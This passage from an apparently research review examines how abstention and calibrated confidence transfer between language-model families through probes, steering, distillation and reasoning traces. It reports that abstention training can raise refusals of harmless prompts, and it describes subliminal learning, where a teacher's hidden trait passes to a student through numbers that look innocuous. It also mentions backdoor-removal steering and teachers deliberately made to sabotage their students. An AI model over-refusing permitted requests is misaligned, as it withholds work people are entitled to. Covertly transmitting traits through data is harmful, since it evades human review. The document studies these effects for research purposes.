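Models varied a lot in how they used their confidence to decide whether to abstain. When given the option, they abstained on 27% to 82% of questions, depending on the model. In another test, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. A change in GPT-4o's confidence influenced its decision 1.8 times as much as an equal change in the threshold. This ratio was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced few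 abstentions in Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find a better one.

This difference in wording could matter for borrowed traces. If a small change in a prompt can determine whether Gemma acts on its confidence at all, a trace in Qwen's wording may not teach Gemma to do so, even though Gemma has a suitable signal. A developer could fix that by rewording the traces, but only if the student has a matching signal.

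### Abstention and safety refusal in three families

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* applies one method to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using 213 sets of four similar questions. In one set, the model should abstain when asked for a fictional character's phone number, refuse for safety reasons when asked for a private resident's number, and answer the two matching control questions about the Library of Congress and a building's management office.

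Subtracting the average hidden state on the controls from the hidden states for abstention and for safety refusal gives a direction for each. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.79 in Llama and Qwen and 0.71 in Gemma, and it was 0.78 in the newer Qwen3.5-9B and 0.72 in Gemma-3-12B. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and random ones in a space this large have a similarity close to 0. So in all five models, the direction for declining was much the same whether the model lacked knowledge or was avoiding harm. The two directions diverged mostly in the final layers, where the abstention direction favoured words about availability and the safety direction favoured words about law and privacy.

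The overlap was also consistently asymmetric. Probes trained to separate safety refusals from their controls correctly classified 80% to 86% of the abstention questions and controls. Probes trained on abstention were only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety refusals and their controls, where guessing would give 50%.

The shared part of the direction may cause a practical problem. When the researchers trained each model on abstention data alone, refusals of harmless prompts on a safety test rose from 26.4% to 59.6% in Llama and from 35.3% to 54.8% in Qwen, but fell from 82.8% to 68.6% in Gemma. Safety training afterwards brought the rates down to between 15% and 32%. A developer who borrows abstention data should therefore check safety behaviour, even if the data contains no harmful requests.

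Steering increased refusals strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma. The scale of the intervention may explain this more simply than a difference between families. The researchers used the same range of strengths, up to α = 20, for every model, but a strength of 20 could be large for Llama and small for Gemma. The settings that Ferrando and colleagues used imply that hidden states in their Gemma model had a length of roughly 200 to 275, and in one experiment they used a strength of 100 for Gemma and 20 for Llama. Scaling the strength to the length of each model's hidden states, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer.

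The choice of questions may also make the families look more alike than they are. The researchers kept only the sets on which every model behaved as intended, which excludes questions that one family can answer and another can't. Borrowed labels are wrong on those questions. Also, no model can know a fictional character's phone number, so the abstention direction may represent impossible requests more than gaps in a particular model's knowledge.

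### Confident mistakes about familiar subjects

Some mistakes leave hardly any sign inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives Portland as her birthplace, the answer has little connection to her name. If it gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, the wrong answer comes from a real association between Obama and the city.

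To sort mistakes into the two kinds, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The proportions for Mistral-7B were similar.

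The researchers then tested how well several signals separate each kind of mistake from correct answers. The table shows AUROCs:

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

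Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and only weakly show whether the result is true. The features for unknown entities fit this conclusion well because they respond to a name, and a model can recognise Obama's name but still get his birthplace wrong.

Wikipedia page views for a subject, which are measured independently of the model, predict unassociated hallucinations almost as well as a probe on LLaMA's hidden states. Much of what looks like a model's representation of its own ignorance could therefore be a representation of how obscure the subject is. That representation would be similar in any model trained on large amounts of web text, which would also help explain why correctness predictors work across families.

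Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of LLaMA-3-8B to abstain, using 1,000 unassociated hallucinations relabelled with abstentions and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of associated ones and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The training therefore didn't help it tell right answers from wrong ones on familiar subjects. A version trained on associated hallucinations instead abstained on only 33% of associated hallucinations and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

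We can estimate what this means for precision by applying the first version's abstention rates to all of LLaMA's answers:

| | Before training | Still answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 2,472 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,012 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 1,329 |
| Precision | 28.5% | 51.4% |

Precision nearly doubles, but associated hallucinations rise from 16% to 43% of the errors. Their share would be even larger on popular subjects. In the most popular group, 52% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so at the same rates, associated hallucinations would make up about 62% of the remaining errors.

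These results limit how much transfer can be expected to achieve. LLaMA was trained on data describing its own mistakes, so the labels matched the model and no second family was involved, yet it still failed to abstain on most associated hallucinations. A student trained on another model's data may therefore miss these mistakes no more often than it would if trained on its own. The verification traces that Altinisik and colleagues built probably contain few such mistakes, because a model tends to repeat a confident mistake and their filter removed repeated mistakes.

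There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, though. Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned only one model, on only 2,000 examples. More data might help somewhat, but the weak probe results suggest that the model's internal states contain little information that fine-tuning could use.

### Translating one model's signals into another's

If two families have similar signals in different coordinates, it may be possible to translate between them. The usual approach is to run both models on the same texts, collect their hidden states, and fit a matrix *W* that makes

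Σ ‖W h_A(x) − h_B(x)‖²

as small as possible, where *h_A(x)* and *h_B(x)* are the hidden states of models A and B on text *x*. Multiplying a direction from A by *W* then gives a candidate direction in B, which researchers can test by steering B with it. To reuse a probe trained on A, they fit a map in the opposite direction and translate B's hidden states before applying it.

Some steering directions can be transferred from one model to another. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among LLMs on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, found that linear maps could align concepts between different models well enough for a steering direction from one to control another. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned maps to transfer steering directions for refusing harmful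 requests and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Their experiments included Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

A harder test would translate a direction for not knowing a fact from one model to the other and try it on questions that only one of them can answer. No such test appears to have been published. On ordinary questions, a translated direction could succeed just by detecting obscure subjects, since both models respond to those.

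Even a perfect map between the hidden states of models A and B wouldn't show that text from A can teach B to abstain, because a text dataset doesn't contain the hidden states used to fit the map. The result of training depends on whether B's own signal of uncertainty tends to be present when the reply is an abstention.

The overlap already estimated for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B gives a rough idea of how often that would happen. Of every 100 questions, both models answer about 62 correctly, only Gemma 15, only Qwen 5 and neither 18. Suppose each model's sign of doubt is present exactly when it would answer wrongly. With simple "I don't know" labels made by Qwen, the Gemma student would see:

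- an abstention on 18 of the 23 questions where it is in doubt, or 78%
- an abstention on 15 of the 77 questions where it isn't, or 19%

With Gemma's labels, the Qwen student would be trained to abstain on 18 of 33 doubtful questions (55%) and 5 of 67 others (7%). In both cases, the student's doubt predicts the borrowed labels well, so training should connect doubt with abstaining, even if the teacher represents doubt differently. Real signals are noisier than this, which would weaken the connection, and filtering the verification traces changes the proportions.

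The estimate suggests that a difference in coordinates shouldn't have stopped the students in the trace swap from learning. A stronger version of the hypothesis could still be true. For example, the student's uncertainty signal might appear at a different point in the trace, or the teacher's phrasing might hide it. Adding the Gemma student's own "unknown" direction after training could test this. If the student then abstains after training on Gemma traces but not after training on Qwen traces, the Qwen traces failed to connect the signal to the reply. If it abstains in both cases, the connection exists, and the signal was too weak or absent when it was needed.

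### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case in which training data carries something from teacher to student only when the two models are closely related. The researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on it. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

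The numbers contain no reference to owls that a person could recognise. The preference for owls generally did not pass from teacher to student when they had different base models, which suggests that the numbers held a pattern specific to the teacher's parameters. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably started from the same initial parameters. The preference did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, even though they belong to the same line of models.

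Cloud and colleagues support this with a theorem about models that share an initialisation, meaning that they start from the same parameters. The main idea takes only a few steps:

1. Let both models start at parameters θ. The teacher then changes by a small amount *t*, for example by learning to like owls.
2. On any input, the teacher's output changes by approximately *J t*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output depends on each parameter.
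3. The student is still at θ and takes one small training step to make its output closer to the teacher's. With squared error as the loss, its parameters change by *s* = η *Jᵀ J t*, where η is the step size.
4. The inner product of the two changes is *t* · *s* = η ‖*J t*‖², which is never negative.

Training on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on its output for that input. If *t* was a step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, a small enough step by the student will generally increase its preference for owls too. The argument fails when the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, because its output then depends on its parameters in a different way, and *t* may not correspond to any meaningful change in them.

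The theorem covers a single small step that matches the teacher's full output, whereas the owl experiment used many steps and only the numbers that the teacher produced. To check the idea in a simpler setting, Cloud and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. They then trained a student with the same initialisation to match some of the classifier's outputs that were not digit predictions, using images of random noise. The student recognised more than half of the digits, even though it had never trained on a digit. A student with a different initialisation did not learn to do this.

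Later work has reproduced the effect and found its limits. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of the loss mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually did too. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an apparent exception, in which ordinary-looking text passed on positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and the United Kingdom between model families. But prose can convey an attitude without naming its subject, so this transfer may rely on meaning that any capable model could pick up.

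Subliminal learning shows that a dataset can contain a signal that only models closely related to the one that generated it can learn from. This makes it more plausible that abstention data contains a signal specific to a model family. When a model is unsure, its word choices may change slightly in ways that depend on its parameters, and a student with the same parameters could learn from those changes. This might be one reason why each of the four teachers in the trace swap produced the most abstention when the student was the same model.

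Shared initialisation can't explain why traces from Qwen2.5-3B worked so well for Qwen2.5-7B. The two models have different numbers of parameters, so they can't have started from the same ones. If transfer depended on shared initialisation, these traces should have failed too. They also had little room for hidden signals from the teacher, which wrote only short factual answers, while Gemma-3-27B wrote most of the rest.

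More importantly, the abstention is explicit in those traces. The owl experiment shows that a preference may fail to pass between families when the text never mentions it. It gives no reason to expect the same failure when the behaviour is explicit in the text, since a model from any family can learn to say it loves owls by training on sentences that express a love of owls.

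## Distillation that passes on the teacher's confidence

A text dataset contains the teacher's outputs but not the probabilities it assigned to them or to the alternatives. A developer who can run the teacher can train the student on those probabilities instead, which contain more information about the teacher's confidence. However, the probabilities reflect the teacher's knowledge, so a student that reproduces them may be much too confident given its own knowledge. This can happen even when the teacher and student are the same model.

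### Three forms of distillation

Suppose a teacher, asked where a certain scientist was born, gives "Chicago" a probability of 60% and "Boston" 40%.

The simplest form of distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, as in the trace swap. If the developer collects the teacher's most likely reply, the training example contains "Chicago", and the loss is lowest when the student gives "Chicago" a probability of 100%, so the teacher's 40% probability for "Boston" is lost. Sampling the teacher many times would preserve it, since about 40% of the replies would be "Boston", but a dataset with one reply per question conveys the teacher's doubt only where the reply states it.

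Matching output probabilities avoids this loss of information. At each position in the text, the student trains on the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) ÷ p_S(v)], summed over all tokens v

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The divergence is zero only if the two are equal for every token, so one example is enough to convey the 60–40 split. Researchers call the teacher's probabilities soft labels, as opposed to the hard label "Chicago".

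Soft labels, though, mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about which of several acceptable words comes next. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The student did well in ...", which could continue with "physics", "maths" or "assignments". A teacher model can spread its probability over all three without being uncertain about any fact.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the reply, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position. The student therefore gets feedback on how to continue after its own mistakes. Training usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. A student too small to match the whole distribution tends to concentrate on the teacher's most probable tokens,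 which can make it more confident than the teacher.

Even when the student writes the text, the target probabilities come from the teacher. Comparing the two models' probabilities token by token requires a shared vocabulary, as Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. Different families usually have different vocabularies, so most research on this kind of distillation stays within one family.

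### A teacher that has seen the answer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied a version of on-policy distillation in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question *x* and extra material *z*, such as a correct solution, and the student is given only *x*. The aim is for the model to learn to answer as well without *z* as with it. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, so the two have the same architecture and tokenizer and have learned nearly the same facts.

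Every reply ends with a stated confidence, such as "Confidence: 0.85", and the loss covers those tokens as well as the answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues argue that this makes the student overconfident:

1. Let R = 1 if the answer is right and R = 0 if it is wrong. Without help, the model succeeds with probability μ(x) = P(R = 1 | x). This is the confidence it should state.
2. With the extra material, it succeeds with probability μ_T(x, z) = P(R = 1 | x, z).
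3. If *z* affects the chance of success, μ_T can take several values for the same question. The student doesn't see *z*, so no rule that uses *x* alone can reproduce them all.
4. The student's best guess, in terms of squared error, is the average of μ_T over *z*. If *z* were a random draw from everything that might accompany the question, this average would equal μ(x), and the student would be calibrated.
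5. But developers choose *z* because it helps. The average of μ_T over helpful material is higher than μ(x), and the difference is the student's overconfidence.

Suppose a model gets a chemistry question right 40% of the time. A relevant note raises this to 70%, and a misleading note lowers it to 10%. If half the notes are relevant and half are misleading, average accuracy is 40%, which is the right confidence for the model without notes. If the training material contains only relevant notes, average accuracy is 70%, and a student that learns to state 70% is overconfident by 30 points. If the teacher sees a full solution instead, its accuracy might rise to nearly 100%, and the student would then be overconfident by nearly 60 points.

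This is the same problem as when a smaller LLaMA is trained on a larger one's "I don't know" labels, except that here the teacher's extra knowledge comes from its prompt. It also resembles Gao's argument about human demonstrators, with *z* corresponding to the fact known only to the demonstrator.

Extra material also makes the teacher's choice of words more predictable. If *A* is the reply, its average entropy falls by exactly the amount of information that *z* provides about it:

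H(A | x, z) = H(A | x) − I(A; z | x)

Reverse KL can make the student even sharper than the teacher's average distribution, because the more confident version of the teacher has more influence. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a probability of 98% with one note and 50% with another. Averaging would put the student at 74%. But the distribution with the lowest average reverse KL is proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions. That gives √(0.98 × 0.50) = 0.7 for the answer and √(0.02 × 0.50) = 0.1 for everything else, or 87.5% for the answer after rescaling.

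In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's answer, so the argument about stated confidence is incomplete because it is based on the teacher's success rate on its own answers. When the teacher reaches the confidence tokens, its context contains both the solution and the student's reply. If the solution is A and the student chose B, a teacher that compared them would give a confidence near zero. The student would then train on high confidence after its right answers and low confidence after its wrong ones, and the average target would be the student's true success rate. Privileged information could therefore improve calibration if the teacher used it to check the answer.

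The prompts made that unlikely. In one of the two methods Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested, the demonstration in the teacher's prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher can copy. Removing this line would show how much of the student's confidence comes from copying a number and how much from the imbalance of information.

### What happened to the models' confidence

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One task was multiple-choice chemistry, and the other was choosing and calling the right software tool for a user's request. The extra material is a reference answer from the dataset in SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) and one of the model's own successful attempts in SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization).

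Each cell of the table gives average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. A positive result means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 89.7 − 31.0 = 58.7 | 97.2 − 49.1 = 48.1 | 93.5 − 80.6 = 12.9 |
| Qwen, tools | 97.1 − 64.7 = 32.4 | 99.6 − 67.6 = 32.0 | 97.3 − 66.2 = 31.1 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 83.1 − 33.8 = 49.3 | 88.2 − 45.2 = 43.0 | 94.9 − 63.0 = 31.9 |
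| Olmo, tools | 91.1 − 54.4 = 36.7 | 98.1 − 67.6 = 30.5 | 98.5 − 68.0 = 30.5 |

In all eight cases that Zhang, Peng and colleagues report, distillation raised confidence but raised accuracy more, so the gap between them narrowed, although Qwen's barely changed on tool use. These results don't support the paper's claim that distillation made overconfidence worse.

Confidence ended up near 100% however accurate the model was. After SDPO, Qwen was right 81% of the time in chemistry and 66% of the time on tool use, yet it was more confident on tool use. A wider set of Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all stated confidence close to 100% after SDFT.

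The researchers used a version of AUROC that gives no credit for ties to measure whether confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen on tool use, it fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT. It also fell for Olmo in chemistry but rose in the other two cases, so distillation doesn't always weaken this separation.

Both models were badly overconfident before the experiment, so the results show that distillation can leave overconfidence in place while accuracy improves. They are weaker evidence that distillation creates overconfidence. The student and teacher were nearly the same model, from the same family, so differences in how families represent uncertainty can't explain the results.

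### Replacing the stated confidence

The remedy that Zhang, Peng and colleagues propose keeps the teacher's help with answering but takes the confidence from the student's own record. They call it CaOPD, for calibration-aware on-policy distillation:

1. The student answers a training question eight times without the extra material.
2. A checker grades the answers. If five are right, the confidence target is 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625.
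3. The target replaces the stated confidence at the end of the student's reply, and also any confidence in the teacher's extra material.
4. Distillation continues as before.

The student improves during training, so the method keeps drawing new answers to update the targets. With fewer than eight answers per question, the targets were too coarse and the model stayed overconfident.

The next table compares SDFT with and without the replacement. The gap is again confidence minus accuracy in percentage points.

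| Model and task | Accuracy, SDFT | Accuracy, CaOPD | Gap, SDFT | Gap, CaOPD | ECE, SDFT | ECE, CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 49.1% | 50.0% | 48.1 | −11.8 | 0.486 | 0.266 |
| Qwen, tools | 67.6% | 70.6% | 32.0 | −0.7 | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 45.2% | 44.8% | 43.0 | 8.1 | 0.429 | 0.176 |
| Olmo, tools | 67.6% | 72.1% | 30.5 | 17.0 | 0.304 | 0.177 |

Calibration improved in all four cases with almost no loss of accuracy, but the remaining calibration errors are large. For Qwen on tool use, average confidence almost equals accuracy, but the ECE of 0.228 shows that this is mostly because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

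SDFT already needs the correct answers that a checker seems to require, because it uses them in its demonstrations. For tasks without a reliable checker, the researchers tried counting how many of the student's eight answers agreed with the answer the model gave when it saw the extra material. This worked nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.271 for Qwen in chemistry, compared with 0.266 using the checker.

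The researchers also trained the models on tool use and tested them on chemistry, and they say CaOPD teaches a general skill of turning inner uncertainty into stated confidence. Qwen's ECE was lower with CaOPD than with SDFT (0.358 against 0.599). But it gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones no more often than with SDFT (0.348 against 0.353), so on the new task it had mostly learned to state lower confidence. Olmo's ranking of right answers over wrong ones, however, improved from 0.287 with SDFT to 0.411 with CaOPD.

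Like knowledge probing, CaOPD takes its labels from the model being trained, so a developer could use it with a teacher from another family, at least when the confidence is expressed in ordinary text. Zhang, Peng and colleagues didn't try this.

### Reading confidence from the teacher's hidden states

A teacher's internal states may contain better information about its reliability than its output probabilities do. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, tried to extract this information with a probe and train a student on the probe's predictions. Theirs is the only study here in which distillation clearly crosses families. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the student was Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base, which has only 86 million parameters and classifies text rather than generating it. The models' different vocabularies didn't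 matter because the student matched probabilities for a handful of answer options, not for tokens.

The probe was a small neural network trained on the correct answers. Its input was Qwen's hidden state at the last token from all 28 layers, or 100,352 numbers per question. Brown and Russell then trained one DeBERTa student on Qwen's output probabilities and another on the probe's. For both students, a smaller part of the loss came from the correct answers.

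They examined confidence on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options each. Confidence here means the average probability a model gives to its preferred option across the test questions.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, the teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student taught from Qwen's outputs | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe on Qwen's hidden states | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
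| Student taught from the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The student that learned from Qwen's outputs acquired most of Qwen's overconfidence. The probe was more accurate than Qwen, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy. The student that learned from the probe was much less overconfident.

Brown and Russell conclude that the hidden states contained usable uncertainty and that Qwen's output layer distorted it. That layer learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and they see no reason to expect it to be good at dividing probability among the letters A to E.

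Unlike Qwen's output layer, however, the probe had the advantage of being trained on the correct answers to this kind of question. Such training penalises confident mistakes, so it tends to bring average confidence into line with accuracy whatever the input. The same labels might have corrected the confidence of Qwen's outputs. For example, one could flatten Qwen's probabilities until its average confidence fell to 44.7%, then train a student on them. If that student were as well calibrated as the probe's, Qwen's outputs would already have contained enough usable uncertainty and needed only rescaling.

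Brown and Russell ran two versions that bear on this question but reported only their accuracy. Fine-tuning Qwen on the correct answers raised its accuracy to 52.3%, and a student taught from its outputs reached 27.8%. A probe trained without correct answers, using only the fact that exactly one option must be right, produced a student with 28.5% accuracy. If the second student was also well calibrated, that would be good evidence for their account.

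None of the students learned much algebra. Guessing would score 20%, and a DeBERTa model trained only on the correct answers reached 29.3%, almost the same as the probe's student. Average confidence doesn't show whether a student is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

Still, the experiment shows that confidence, justified or not, can pass from Qwen to an unrelated model. DeBERTa didn't need to represent uncertainty the way Qwen does, because the probe had already turned Qwen's hidden states into five probabilities. The result is some evidence against the idea that differences between families completely block the transfer of uncertainty.

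### When soft labels help

Other researchers recommend distillation as a cure for overconfidence, because hard labels reward a model for putting all its probability on one token and soft labels don't. Whether this helps depends on how good the teacher's probabilities are.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained two small students from 17 teachers and looked at which teachers produced the most accurate students. The teacher's calibration error explained 92% of the variation in one student's accuracy and 90% in the other's. The teacher's accuracy explained 68% and 56%.

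They offer a short derivation to explain why. Suppose a fraction *k* of the teacher's probabilities is overconfident error, and treat that part as if it were a hard label:

teacher's probabilities = (1 − k) × calibrated soft label + k × hard label

If the loss gives weight λ to the teacher and 1 − λ to the hard label, the calibrated soft label gets weight λ(1 − *k*). With λ = 0.9, this weight is 0.9 for a calibrated teacher (*k* = 0). At *k* = 0.8 it falls to 0.18, and the student trains mostly on hard labels.

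The derivation assumes that the teacher's excess confidence is in the correct answer. That may be reasonable for an accurate image classifier, but Qwen was wrong on more than half of the algebra problems, so much of its excess confidence must have been in wrong answers. In that case, an overconfident teacher is worse than a hard label.

Kim and colleagues reduced the teachers' overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. Using the scaled teachers in standard distillation raised student accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in six pairs of models with similar architectures.

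The main evidence in this study concerns the student's accuracy, and a student can be poorly calibrated even when its teacher is well calibrated. If the student copies the teacher's confidence but is right less often, it is overconfident. Temperature scaling fits the teacher's confidence to the teacher's own accuracy, so it doesn't correct for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

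For language models, Nguyen and colleagues compared soft and hard labels in three teacher-student pairs, each within one model family: Llama-2 13B teaching 7B, Llama-3.1 70B teaching 8B, and Qwen2.5 32B teaching 7B. After training on general instructions, the students summarised news articles, and an automatic judge assessed whether the articles supported the summaries. On BBC articles, soft labels raised the score from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama-2, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama-3.1 and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen, in each case with the heaviest weight on the teacher. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

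These improvements are small, and another measure of hallucination improved for Qwen but got worse for Llama-2 on both sets of articles. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't measure the students' calibration after distillation.

The gains, if real, are compatible with the argument about privileged information. When two models summarise an article, both have read it, so the teacher seldom needs a fact that the student lacks. The teacher's doubts about what the article supports are therefore likely to be appropriate for the student too. That isn't true of trivia questions, which the models have to answer from memory.

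Another approach is to ignore the teacher where it is unsure. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, found that a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA teacher improved its 3-billion-parameter student by about 4% where the teacher was confident and by 0.5% where it wasn't. Their method therefore skips an update when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student isn't. Across five teacher–student pairs, it averaged 20.1 on instruction following, measured by overlap with reference answers, compared with 19.8 for the best standard loss.

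Dropping updates where the teacher is uncertain keeps the student from learning from those uncertain predictions, but it may also remove some of the examples that could have taught the student to be less sure. When the teacher is confident, the method pulls the student toward that confidence, whether or not the student has learned the underlying fact. In each of the study's eight pairs, including those for code and mathematics, both models are from the same family.

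### Teachers that mislead their students

Zhan and colleagues studied what goes wrong when distillation fails. Their students were Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, each with larger teachers from its own family. For each question, they collected 16 replies from the student and calculated the penalty that reverse KL would give each one. A good teacher should penalise wrong replies more heavily than correct ones.

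Wrong replies often received a lower penalty than correct ones. On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult knowledge questions, this happened on 38% of questions with Gemma-3-12B as the teacher and on 60% with Qwen3-8B. Using the larger Qwen3-32B didn't help, as the figure was 66%. The penalty is summed over all the tokens in a reply, so some wrong replies may have scored well just because they were short. Even so, a student trained on these scores would often learn to prefer its wrong replies.

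To study failure under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned teachers with reinforcement learning. They call this "calibration", by which they mean adjusting how closely the teacher's writing resembles a small model's, rather than matching confidence to accuracy. They trained "distillable" teachers to write text to which a small model of the same family assigns high probability, and "undistillable" teachers to write text to which it assigns low probability. They also rewarded both kinds for correct answers.

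The effect on students was dramatic. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

| | Gemma-3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 78.6% | 83.7% |
| Undistillable teacher | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Student before distillation | 68.9% | 74.4% |
| Student of the original teacher | 70.5% | 74.0% |
| Student of the distillable teacher | 71.0% | 79.2% |
| Student of the undistillable teacher | 27.6% | 26.3% |

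The undistillable teachers were as accurate as the originals, but their students' performance collapsed. A developer therefore can't judge how well a model will teach from its answers alone, even when the teacher and student belong to the same family.

Zhan and colleagues then read the failed students' replies and sorted the mistakes into three types. On knowledge questions, the students often gave fluent but false answers. On reasoning questions, they reached a correct answer, began to recheck it, and changed to a wrong one. Given the same partial replies, the teacher kept the correct answer 89% to 95% of the time. Some students also repeated phrases or stopped following the required format.

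The researchers attribute the false answers to overconfidence inherited from the teacher. They suggest that reinforcement learning taught the teacher to guess rather than admit ignorance, because only a guess can earn a reward, and that distillation passed this tendency on to a student with less knowledge. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and didn't measure any model's confidence. The evidence also comes from students of teachers that the researchers had deliberately made harmful. An ordinary teacher may pass on the same tendency more weakly, or not at all.

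The paper's measurements explain only part of the collapse. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the undistillable Qwen teacher favoured wrong replies on 47.2% of questions and the original on 47.6%. Both teachers also diverged from the student by nearly the same amount on average. Yet the student of the original teacher scored 45.7%, and the student of the undistillable one scored 12.3%.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method for making a teacher more distillable only within Gemma-3 and within Qwen3. It could also work between families, because it compares the probabilities of whole replies, which each model can calculate with its own tokenizer. One could use it to fit a Gemma teacher to a Qwen student, then check whether the student's confidence improves along with its accuracy.

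## Reasoning traces from one family used to train another

Text is easier to transfer between model families than probabilities, because any student model can process it with its own tokenizer. The best-known transfers of this kind use reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length before it replies. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Llama and Qwen models on traces from DeepSeek-R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. One of the resulting Llama models gives slightly more correct answers than the model it started from, but is much worse at declining questions that have no answer.

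There is only weak evidence that the difference between families caused this, although it looks like another case of abstention failing to transfer between them. The student learned the other family's traces well, but lost a tendency to abstain that it already had.

### How DeepSeek made the students

DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on R1's written reasoning and answers, without using R1's probabilities. According to *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters began as Qwen2.5-Math models, and the 14-billion-parameter version began as Qwen2.5-14B. The paper lists no further training for these three models other than fine-tuning on R1's traces.

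The 70-billion-parameter version is the most useful one here because it began as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and which often abstained. Comparing the two models shows how training on the traces affected its existing tendency to abstain.

### Fewer abstentions after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. A typical example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern something nobody knows, or are matters of opinion. A model can abstain by declining, asking for the missing information or pointing out the problem.

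Abstention here covers more than saying "I don't know" to a trivia question. The question omits the dog's weight, so the right reply is the same whatever a model has learned. If a student abstains less on such questions after training on another model's traces, the cause can't be a difference in knowledge between the two models.

The table shows each model's correct abstention rate (the share of questions calling for abstention on which it abstained) and its accuracy on answerable questions. The first two rows compare instruction-tuned models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The last two rows are a control, comparing Tülu 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning that involved no teacher.

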